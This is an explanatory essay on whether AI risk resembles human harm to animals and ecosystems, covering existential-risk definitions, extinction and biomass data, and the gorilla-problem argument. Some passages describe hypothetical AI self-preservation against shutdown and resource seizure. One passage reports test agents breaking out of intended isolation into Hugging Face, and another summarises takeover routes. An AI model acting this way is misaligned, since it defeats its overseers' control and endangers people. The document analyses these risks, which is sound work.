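# Whether advanced AI poses risks unlike human harms to animals and nature

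## What is being compared, and what is a difference in kind?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its dangers by comparing humans' future position with that of other animals today. Humans have more power than any other species, largely because of their mental abilities, and a machine with even greater abilities might gain similar power over humans. Animal advocates draw the same comparison, usually to get people to reconsider what humans do to animals now.

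The everyday form of the warning is that AI may treat us as we treat animals. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an October 2026 article by the American campaign group Rise for Animals, recounts a news interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares described a future in which machines that hate no one gather power, use up critical resources and leave the world uninhabitable for people. One of the anchors thought of the ants in her kitchen, which she kills and poisons only because she does not want them there. She expected a more intelligent AI to treat humans by the same logic.

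The comparison depends on which animal the speaker has in mind. Humans kill ants that are in the way, but they raise and kill chickens and cattle because they have a use for them. Chimpanzees are mostly neither pests nor livestock, but their survival, like that of many species, now depends on what humans decide to preserve, as The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* points out. An argument that answers one of these fears may not address another. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book by the writer Gregory Stock, argues that a future AI would have no need to get rid of humans because they are so useful. That may reassure someone who fears humans will be treated like ants, but being useful has done little to protect chickens. Rise for Animals suggests that "human farming" could be a more frightening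 outcome than extinction.

### Three claims inside the warning

The warning contains a prediction, a judgement and a charge of inconsistency. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

People who predict that AI could do this to humans have two different causes in mind. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the more common one, which is that AIs might attack humans to acquire resources and protect themselves, as humans do when they attack other species and each other. Rise for Animals adds training as a second possible cause. AI systems learn from material that humans produced, much of which assumes that more intelligent beings may use less intelligent ones, and a system could apply that principle to humans. If AI learns its conduct from people, treating animals better might make AI safer, as Rise for Animals concludes, but it would do little about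 a risk that comes from competition for resources. The Rise for Animals article cites no experiment in which a model extended this principle from animals to humans, so the training explanation is for now a conjecture.

The judgement is that such treatment of humans would be at least as bad as what humans do to animals. No fact about machines can settle this. Two people may agree on every detail of the forecast and still disagree about this judgement, because one gives a hen's suffering nearly as much weight as a person's and the other gives it almost none.

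The charge of inconsistency is that humans fear AI will do to them what they do to animals. Rise for Animals writes that AI experts have named as a worst case "the same treatment we defend as acceptable for other animals". The journalist Marina Bolotnikova, quoted in TIME, makes a related complaint: people excuse cruelty to animals by appealing to their own "purportedly superior intellect", and she doubts that they would recognise feeling in a machine either. Whether or not the fear is well founded, the charge applies only to people who defend the treatment of animals on grounds that would equally permit an AI to mistreat humans. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky reply in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) that they care about "the welfare of minds in general", including minds that run on transistors. Even if the charge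 is fair, it does not make AI less dangerous.

### Existential risk

Much of the literature on AI describes the danger as an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people are at risk) and intensity (how badly each would fare). Scope may be personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable, so that the victims can recover or cope, or terminal, so that they die or suffer irreversible damage to their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom writes that such an outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

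The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" does not mention animals or ecosystems, and the rest of the paper confirms that Bostrom measured disasters by what they do to humankind. He gives threats to the planet's biodiversity as an example of a global but endurable risk, though he adds that an endurable risk may be very serious and quite unacceptable. He also leaves loss of biodiversity out of his list of sudden extinctions because he considers it too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

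Bostrom's phrase could also cover an AI built on Earth, which would be intelligent and Earth-originating. A literal reader could therefore question whether an existential catastrophe had occurred if the AI killed every human and flourished. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, raised a similar difficulty in *The Precipice*, a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute. If humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved, the phrase would technically cover that species, which Ord does not want to count. He prefers humanity "or our rightful heirs", who might include artificial intelligences if they could fulfil the potential humans have.

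Ord's own, shorter definition, from his book *The Precipice*, is that an existential risk "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his caution that this focus on humanity does not exclude the value of the environment, other animals or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos: "It is not that I think only humans count". So the definition specifies that humanity's potential is at stake, but not what would make a future good.

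A third definition goes further in that direction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) see a problem with the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether this is a permanent loss. They propose instead that an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a good future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is one in ten. The takeover then cuts the expected value from 100 to 10, and a later event that makes escape impossible destroys the remaining 10. By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want. A person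 who cares about coral reefs for their own sake may therefore include them, and a dead ocean could in principle count as an existential catastrophe even if humans survived.

Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys these and other options, including what sort of probability such a sum should use. The disputes concern borderline cases. On all the main accounts, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The regime without an exit is also an example of value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change those values.

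### The machine in the comparison

The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The worry is that such a system could be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers intended or from what people would accept, since ability alone would not make it dangerous. Misalignment can arise without malice or even a bad instruction. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy, a machine ordered to end all disease, pollution or war sets about killing every biological organism.

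Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation of why a machine with a harmless goal might come into conflict with people. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence given a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The same reasoning applies outside mathematics, since a machine designing bridges could also benefit from more computing power and could not finish its task if someone switched it off.

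### Four views of what counts

Whether such an outcome would be worse than what humans have done to other species depends on which beings have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Most views on this fall into four groups, and they differ in how they judge a company that cuts down an old forest to build a data centre, a warehouse of computers like those that run AI systems.

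Anthropocentrism is the view that only humans matter for their own sake, or that they matter far more than anything else. An anthropocentrist considers the people downstream who lose their protection from floods, the walkers who loved the place, and the jobs and services that the data centre will bring. On this view, a woodpecker matters mainly because people enjoy it or depend on it.

A sentientist believes that every being that can feel matters for its own sake, and that nothing else does. The woodpecker, the bats and the deer now count directly, as do the beetles if they feel anything, but the oaks do not. If the company could first move every feeling creature to an equally good home without distress, a sentientist would have little reason to object.

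A biocentrist would still object, because biocentrism holds that every living thing, including plants, has a good of its own that counts morally. On this view, each oak and fern the company destroys is a loss, whether or not anything felt it. Ecocentrism gives value to wholes such as species, ecosystems and the land. An ecocentrist may accept that individual trees fall all the time in a healthy forest, but would object that this forest is gone, with its soils and dependent species, and that ten thousand saplings planted in rows on another site would not replace it.

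Anthropocentrism is different from the belief that humans are factually unlike other animals. In *Questioning Human Exceptionalism*, Hagens introduces the primatologist Christine Webb, who argues that tool use, empathy and culture occur in various forms in other species, and that a belief in human separateness and superiority is at the root of the ecological crisis. Her evidence counts against ranking humans first on the grounds that only they have such traits. It does not address the view that humans come first simply because they are human, which is open to a different charge, speciesism, meaning giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

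### Kind and degree

Two cases differ in degree when they involve different amounts of the same thing, and in kind when a consideration present in one is absent from the other. A flood that drowns a thousand people differs in degree from a flood that drowns ten. A flood caused by someone opening the sluice gates on purpose differs in kind from a natural flood, even if only one person drowns, because it involves a wrongdoer. A difference in kind can therefore be much smaller than a difference in degree.

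A difference in kind is easy to confuse with a difference in degree. Bostrom calls the types of risk in his scheme "qualitatively distinct", but he defines them by scope and intensity, which are both matters of degree. His best candidate for a difference in kind is the distinction between endurable and terminal disasters, since there is no recovery from a terminal one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord doubt that this line is so sharp. They argue that potential is not binary, and that the chance of recovery can be one in two or one in a million. They define an existential catastrophe as a very large loss, with no exact threshold for "large".

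Which considerations are present also depends on one's ethics. A strict anthropocentrist holds that humans matter for their own sake and dodos do not, so the death of the last human differs in kind from the death of the last dodo. To a sentientist, both are deaths of a feeling being, so any difference in kind would have to lie elsewhere.

### Six respects of comparison

The harm humans do to other species and the harm AI might do to humans can differ in who acts, who suffers, how much they destroy, whether anyone can reverse them, whether the victims can protect themselves, and what the world loses. They may differ in kind in one of these respects and only in degree, or not at all, in the rest.

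An AI actor may not share human drives. The columnist Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, suspects that people project human habits of dominance onto machines, which did not evolve under scarcity and competition as humans did. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with many different goals would seek power as a means to them, even without an inherited taste for it. But the actor behind an AI harm may also be human. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The real AI nightmare* (2024) argues that a "human-aligned" AI is essentially as good or as dangerous as the people who design it.

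The victims of advanced AI could be humans, animals, or both. Humanity has often benefited at the expense of other sentient beings, so an AI that served its owners perfectly could still be a disaster for animals. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) notes that people rarely discuss AI's effects on animals.

How much a harm destroys depends on whether we count individuals or species. The Los Angeles Times estimates that billions of animals are in captivity at any given time in the United States alone, and there are about eight billion people. Counted by individuals, the harm to animals is already on the scale of human extinction, even though human extinction would be the loss of one species.

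Permanence is part of the definition of an existential risk, but other harms can be permanent too, such as the extinction of a bird species. When Bostrom classes threats to biodiversity as endurable, he means that humanity could recover from them.

Animals cannot stop humans now. *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that earlier animals could have prevented factory farming only by keeping humans from becoming so intelligent or by ensuring that humans valued animal welfare. No animal could attempt either, but humans can foresee the danger from AI and can still decide whether to build a superintelligence and what it should value. According to the post, humans would lose this advantage once an unaligned superintelligence existed, and would then be as helpless as animals are today. AI researchers call this the gorilla problem.

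Bostrom (2006), in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, begins with the estimate that about 99.9 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and asks when humans will join them. Seen this way, human extinction would be one more instance of a very common event, but many people feel that it would be different because science, art and all later generations would be lost too. People disagree about whether a group's extinction involves such a further loss, beyond the suffering and deaths that bring it about, and whether this is true only of humans or also of the dodo.

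## What have humans done to animals, plants and land?

As humans spread across the world, they exterminated many of the largest land animals and about a thousand species of island bird. They have since converted more than a third of the land to crops and pasture, and their livestock now far outweigh all wild mammals. Some of the harm came from hunting and from breeding animals for use, but much of it was a side effect of other work, such as clearing a forest to grow wheat. Island snails and birds account for a large share of recorded recent extinctions, while most of the individual animals people kill are fish and chickens.

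### The loss of large mammals

Mammoths, ground sloths and many other large mammals died out during the last 132,000 years. Over the same period, the climate swung between warm and glacial conditions and modern humans settled most of the world, so either could be the cause. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, used geography to separate the two. They listed 177 mammal species of at least 10 kilograms that had disappeared from the world or from a whole continent more than 1,000 years ago, then calculated the share of large mammal species lost in each of 229 regions.

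If climate was the main cause, the losses should be heaviest where temperature and rainfall changed most between the coldest part of the last ice age and today. If humans were the main cause, the losses should be heaviest in Australia and the Americas, where the animals had never met any kind of human before *Homo sapiens* arrived, and lightest in sub-Saharan Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors.

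The history of human settlement alone accounted for 64 per cent of the variation between regions in losses of large mammals, while the best model using only climate accounted for 20 per cent. No region of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 per cent of its large mammals, but Uruguay lost 78 per cent, although the climate had changed about as much in Africa as in South America. Sandom and colleagues also considered whether a changing climate had weakened the animals before hunters wiped them out. If so, the effect of climate should have been strongest where hunters were new. They found no effect of climate there, and only a weak one in Europe and Asia.

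A comparison of regions cannot show how people caused the extinctions, whether by hunting or by burning the vegetation. Other kinds of evidence do support the human explanation. According to a 2024 review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, well-dated extinctions in places without earlier humans always fall around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, turned to the genetics of large species that are still alive, and found that their numbers also fell with human expansion rather than with climate change. For Australia, Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, came to a similar conclusion. The role of climate remains in dispute for particular species, as Hatfield,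 Allen and colleagues note in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*

Hatfield and colleagues report that the later settlement of Pacific islands, over the last 3,500 years, led to the extinction of an estimated 1,000 bird species. Worldwide, about 12 per cent of bird species have gone extinct in the last 130,000 years. At least 351 mammal species have gone extinct in the last 126,000 years, 80 of them since 1500, according to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*.

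### Recent extinctions against the background rate

Species also die out without human influence, so biologists compare recent losses with a background rate, which they estimate mainly from fossils. They usually measure both in extinctions per million species-years, where a million species-years is equivalent to 10,000 species observed for a century. Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven (2020) use a background rate of two extinctions per million species-years in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*.

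About 5,700 mammal species are alive today. At a background rate of two extinctions per million species-years, a group that size should lose about six species in 500 years. Mammals have lost 80, roughly 14 times as many. Estimates of the background rate vary, however, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* cites one of 0.4 for mammals. At that rate, they should have lost about one species, and the recent rate is 70 times the background. Ceballos and colleagues used the higher background rate of two in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* (2015) and found that vertebrates had disappeared up to 100 times faster than normal over the last century.

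Plants are also going extinct faster than the background rate. *Widespread homogenization of plant communities in the Anthropocene* uses a list of 1,065 plant species that have gone extinct since Linnaeus catalogued the known plants in 1753. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives a current rate of 18 to 26 extinctions per million species-years, roughly 50 to 500 times the background rate of 0.05 to 0.35.

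The fossil record and the modern record of extinctions both have large gaps. Fossils mostly record widespread species with hard parts, and their dates are so coarse that a short burst of extinctions can look like a slow decline. Hatfield and colleagues cite an estimate that a future palaeontologist would miss 66 to 98 per cent of the present extinction rate, because so many of the species now dying out live in places where fossils rarely form. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global list of species at risk, has assessed about 90 per cent of land vertebrates but only 2 per cent of known invertebrates, according to *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law*. Many species probably vanished before anyone described them. A few species presumed extinct have been found alive, such as the Lord Howe stick insect, which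 was rediscovered in 2001 after nearly a century, according to Discover.

### Is it a mass extinction?

Palaeontologists recognise five mass extinctions, the last of which killed the dinosaurs other than birds 66 million years ago. Barnosky and colleagues proposed in 2011 that an event should count as a mass extinction if at least 75 per cent of species disappear in less than two million years. Hatfield and colleagues report that group's estimates of how soon present losses could reach that level. If every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that pace, land mammals, birds and amphibians would reach the 75 per cent level in about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, they would take 4,450 to 11,330 years.

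John Wiens and Kristen Saban, two American biologists, challenged this kind of projection in a series of papers in 2025. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* counts 102 genera, or groups of closely related species, that had died out since 1500. They made up 0.45 per cent of the genera that the IUCN had assessed. About three-quarters had lived only on islands, and the losses peaked in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In a further study of 912 extinct species, which Stolte (2025) describes in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, Wiens and Saban found that rats, goats and other introduced species had caused most of the island extinctions. Most threatened species today live on the mainland, where the main danger is habitat loss. It is therefore a mistake to project future losses from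 the old island extinctions, because the species at risk and the main threat to them are now different.

Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine argue that researchers should divide known extinctions by the number of species that someone has checked, not by all named species (Arizona Daily Star, 2025). About 300 of the 6,000 mollusc species that biologists have evaluated, or 5 per cent, are extinct, and nobody knows how many of the tens of thousands of others are. This is a fair objection to any total that counts unexamined species as survivors. It is weaker against the figure of 0.45 per cent for genera, which already leaves out genera that the IUCN has not assessed. The species that biologists have checked may also not be representative of the rest.

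In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich give a different reply. Ceballos calls the dispute largely semantic, and Ehrlich argues that the number of extinct species matters little if most insects disappear and only a small population of each species is left. Their point is about what species do for people and other animals, and a species can become too rare to pollinate crops or feed birds long before it goes extinct.

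The two sides agree on more of the facts than the argument suggests, and disagree mainly about whether the current rate of extinction will last. Wiens told Science News that climate change could still destroy 30 or 40 per cent of species in the next hundred years. *Forty years later*, a review of the five mass extinctions, describes the current rate of loss as perhaps the second fastest in half a billion years, but the total so far as very small. Both can be true because 500 years is a very short time geologically. For 75 per cent of species to be lost, heavy losses would have to continue after every species now under threat had gone, and Hatfield and colleagues think this would probably require new threats or a chain of collapsing ecosystems. A 2026 preprint, *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, estimates that reaching 75 per cent would take between 2,604 and 34,808 years at present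 rates, and concludes that nobody could be certain until afterwards.

### Biomass and farmland

Extinction figures leave out most of what has happened to animals, because a species that has lost nine-tenths of its members is not counted as extinct. Biomass, the total weight of living things, shows this kind of loss. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo's *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) estimated that livestock made up about 60 per cent of the weight of all mammals, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 4 per cent.

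*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a later study by Milo's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, reports that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute reports that the total weight of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen by 70 per cent, to about 60 million tonnes.

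These figures are rough, since researchers have counted few wild species properly and must estimate the rest. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defended the group's method against critics who had used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon and colleagues consider that figure far too high. Even if the critics were right, wild mammals would weigh only a small fraction of what people and livestock weigh. The distant past is harder to estimate. Our World in Data puts the decline in wild mammals over 100,000 years at roughly 85 per cent. However, *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that common estimates of how many large plant-eaters once lived are very uncertain and may be too low, which would mean the loss was even larger.

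Farming of all kinds now covers about 4.8 billion hectares. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* reports that livestock take up 26 per cent of the world's land, that a third of all arable land grows their feed, and that pasture occupies 70 per cent of the deforested part of the Amazon. Ranchers cleared most of this forest to make pasture, not to harm wildlife.

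### Three ways of doing harm

*Side effects.* People can help wipe out a species without knowing that it exists. The Kauaʻi ʻōʻō was a small grey-brown bird that lived only on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi. Settlers cleared much of the lowland forest, and ships brought rats, which eat eggs and chicks, and mosquitoes, which spread bird malaria to native species with little resistance to it. The last ʻōʻō retreated to high forest that was too cool for most mosquitoes, and storms struck them there in the early 1980s. In 1987 a visitor recorded what seems to have been the last male, singing for a mate.

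Human activity can also cause unintended harm much further away. The Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent, lived on one low island off northern Australia until storms and erosion destroyed its habitat. Hatfield and colleagues describe it as the first mammal whose extinction scientists attribute almost entirely to human-caused climate change. Everyone who had burned a significant amount of coal, oil or gas shared responsibility for the extinction.

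*Deliberate killing.* The passenger pigeon was probably the most common bird in North America in the early nineteenth century, with a population of perhaps three to five billion. It nested in enormous colonies, and people had long hunted it for food. Then the telegraph let professional hunters learn within hours where a colony had settled, and the railways carried them there and took the meat to the cities. By contemporary accounts, hunters at Petoskey, Michigan, killed tens of thousands of birds a day for months in 1878. Meanwhile, loggers and farmers were cutting down the forests whose acorns and beechnuts fed the flocks.

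In 1857, a committee of the Ohio Senate considered a law to protect the passenger pigeon and concluded that the bird was too prolific to need one. But each pair usually raised only one chick a year, and the birds relied on their numbers to overwhelm predators, so small flocks may have bred badly even where nobody hunted them. Wild passenger pigeons had almost disappeared by 1900, and the last captive bird, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo in September 1914. Hunters made their living from the pigeons and so had reason to want more of them, but no single hunter could save the flocks by killing fewer birds.

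Industrial hunting did similar damage at sea. Fishing and whaling have halved the movement of marine animals since 1850, according to Milo (2025), which measures movement by multiplying the animals' weight by the distance they travel. In pest control, people kill animals to get rid of them rather than to use their bodies. From 1888 to 1909, Tasmania's government paid bounties for the thylacine, a marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

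*Breeding for use.* The broiler, a chicken raised for meat, has the opposite history to the pigeon's. Chickens descend from the red junglefowl of South and South-East Asia and are now the most numerous birds on Earth. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that domestic poultry weigh nearly three times as much as all wild birds combined. A broiler typically lives for about six weeks.

Breeders have made meat chickens grow much faster. Zuidhof and colleagues, in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (2014), raised all three types of chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks the 1957 type weighed about 0.9 kilograms, the 1978 type 1.8 and the 2005 type 4.2. Fast growth strains the legs and heart, and farmers have to ration the food of the parent birds, which would otherwise become too heavy to breed well. These parent birds are hungry for much of their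 lives because humans have bred them to have large appetites.

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for meat each year, according to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, and about nine in ten are chickens. Official figures record fish by weight. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke use those weights to estimate that people catch between one and two trillion wild fish a year and kill around a hundred billion farmed ones. To a sentientist, this may be the greatest harm that humans do, but a person who values only species would find little to object to in the broiler shed itself, since chickens are in no danger of dying out.

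### Protection

Humans have also saved species, sometimes when very few individuals remained. Whalers had reduced the humpback whales of the western South Atlantic to about 450 by the 1950s. After governments restricted and then halted commercial whaling, the population grew to around 25,000. Wiens, quoted by Stolte, gives conservation as one reason extinction rates have fallen. Another possible reason is that many of the most vulnerable island species had already died out. Conservation on islands often involves killing, because poisoning every rat may be the surest way to save a ground-nesting bird. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that such targeted work can be very effective, but that success is uneven and small compared with the overall decline.

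Protection usually came after the damage was obvious. The United States passed its Endangered Species Act in 1973, almost sixty years after the death of Martha, the last known passenger pigeon. Congress excluded any insect pest whose protection would pose an overwhelming risk to people. Animals cannot vote or sue on their own behalf, so they depend on humans who care about them and can win an argument against those who profit from harming them. Whales and eagles have far more of these supporters than snails do.

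Welfare law is similarly uneven. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned barren battery cages for laying hens from 2012. In the United States, the federal law on humane slaughter requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs and sheep insensible to pain before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture does not apply it to poultry, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. Protecting whales imposed costs on a small industry already in decline, whereas better lives for broiler chickens would raise the price of a food most people buy every week.

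### A gradual and partial harm

Many of these losses were too slow for anyone to notice at the time. If a herd of 10,000 mammoths grows by 3 per cent a year and hunters kill 4 per cent, the herd shrinks by 1 per cent a year and takes about 70 years to halve. A hunter would see little change from one season to the next, but after about 460 years fewer than a hundred would remain. The passenger pigeon declined much faster, but even that took decades and involved thousands of hunters, loggers, railway workers and customers.

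Most people who drove species toward extinction were after meat or land and did not stop when the animals became scarce. Few wanted a species to disappear, though there were exceptions, such as the campaigns against wolves and the slaughter of the American bison, which some army officers welcomed as a way to subdue the Plains peoples who depended on the herds.

The destruction is also incomplete. None of the projections that Hatfield and colleagues review shows 75 per cent of species dying out from currently known threats. Some wild animals have even gained from what humans did to others. White-tailed deer have the highest total weight of any wild land mammal, according to Scientific American, and wild boar have benefited from the removal of wolves and other predators, but neither species owes its success to people deciding it deserved to live.

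## Does human power over other species show what AI could do to humans?

Human actions have caused white-tailed deer to thrive and thylacines to go extinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, fears that the fate of humans could one day depend on machines in the same way. He calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", Russell writes.

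He defines the gorilla problem as a question: can humans keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines? Other writers often treat it as an argument that they cannot. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Humans have power over other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Greater intelligence would give those machines power over humans, just as it gave humans power over other species.
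4. When one kind of being has that much power over another, the future of the weaker depends on what the stronger does.

If all four are true, humanity's future would depend on what the machines did, but they would not necessarily do harm. Russell argues separately that they would, based on the goals such machines are likely to have.

The worry is older than AI. In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Russell discusses, opponents of machinery warn that people will end up at least as far below machines as "the beasts of the field" are below people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned the novel in a 1951 lecture in which he predicted that machines would at some stage take control.

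The comparison with animals was common in the press in autumn 2026. Nate Soares, in the television interview that Rise for Animals recounts, imagined machines ruining the world for people with the excuse "Sorry, it's nothing personal". In September, Russell told an Indian broadcaster that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could make them extinct because they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Laidlaw (2026), in *AI, animals and us*, an opinion piece for the Winnipeg Free Press, described superintelligence as an emerging species and urged people to re-examine humanity's ethos. Cocke (2026), in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, cited the preface of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas.

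Soares uses animals to show that serious harm does not require hatred. Russell uses chimpanzees to show that the weaker side may be unable to imagine what will harm it, while Bostrom argues that the weaker side's fate can come to depend on the stronger side. The history of other species supports some of these points much better than others.

### Where human power comes from

Human power over other species rests on the combined intelligence of many people who share a language and tools. An unarmed human would lose a fight with a gorilla. People threaten gorillas with rifles, chainsaws and roads, none of which one person could make from scratch. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, but people began farming only around 12,000 years ago, and there is little sign that individuals had become much cleverer by then. They had more knowledge to build on and could work together in larger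 groups. Bostrom allows for the role of cooperation. In Cocke's summary, gorillas would stand no chance against both human intelligence and humans' ability to coordinate.

A single brilliant program on a sealed computer would therefore have little in common with humans in their power over gorillas, though a large group of cooperating programs would have more. Engineers can copy an AI system quickly, and the copies can exchange messages much faster than people talk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other.

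Intelligence has not given humans power over every other species. People have tried to get rid of rats for centuries, but rats still live in most cities. Humans have been most dangerous to large animals that breed slowly, such as mammoths and gorillas. Humans are also large and breed slowly, so the survival of rats offers little reassurance about what AI could do to humans.

### From animals to machines

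Evolution has shown that a brain can be better than a gorilla's, but it cannot show that people will build a machine more intelligent than themselves. In *The Problem*, a statement of the views of Soares's institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue from computing that human ability is not the upper limit. Their example is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

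A machine can be far ahead of humans by the usual measure and still have a weakness that humans can find and exploit. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), presented to a United States Senate committee, discusses Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Russell's research group found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Gorillas have never found a weakness in humans that would save their forests, but they cannot do the kind of research that exposed this one.

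Forecasts for AI that could beat humans at any cognitive task have moved much earlier since 2024. That year, the economist Edoardo Campanella, writing in the Taipei Times, cited a survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts whose combined forecast gave an even chance of such AI by 2047. By late 2026, most heads of the companies trying to build it expected it between 2027 and 2030, according to Russell in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. These executives see more of the newest models than outsiders do, but they also have a commercial interest in promoting them.

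Some critics doubt that "more intelligent" means anything definite. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so no being can simply be smarter than humans. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees either, yet this has not protected chimpanzees from human power.

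The reply shows that a species can lead in one ability and still be under another's power, but it does not show which abilities a machine would need to gain power over people. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, makes this complaint about the whole comparison. He writes that the gorilla offers listeners "a picture of helplessness", but that anyone who uses it should explain what the machine could do and how that would become power over people who resist. This is a fair demand, and some writers have tried to meet it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, sets out how a takeover might happen in the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He describes the advantages that AI systems might have in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Researchers can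 test an AI's skill at hacking or persuasion directly, without relying on a comparison with animals.

The claim that history best supports is that the weaker side comes to depend on the stronger. Humans hunted both the passenger pigeon and the humpback whale, but stopped in time to save only the whale. Dependence on a stronger being can therefore end in recovery or extinction, and the AI's goals would determine which of these happened to humans.

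### The argument from extinctions without intelligence

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, AI researchers at Google and universities in Montreal, published the essay in 2023. Shortly before, many leading AI scientists had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

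They accept that humans have driven less intelligent species extinct, but they know of no other species that has done so. They also point out that the reverse has happened. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly on land and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, many of them more intelligent than any plant. One hypothesis is that deep roots broke up rock and released nutrients that washed into the sea. The nutrients fed algae, whose decay used up the oxygen that sea animals needed. Geologists have also proposed other causes.

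In their view, species form a web of mutual dependence, not a ladder with the cleverest at the top, and natural selection often favours cooperation between them. When one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for the same resources, by hunting or consuming the other species, or by altering the environment so that the other can no longer live there.

Richards and colleagues argue that AI fits none of these. It does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and cables. A superintelligence could do without humans only if machines ran mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centre construction and all the supply chains between them. Until then, it would need humans much as humans need the plants that produce their oxygen, so it would presumably want to keep them alive. Robotics also advances more slowly than software,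 because nobody can copy a factory the way they copy a program.

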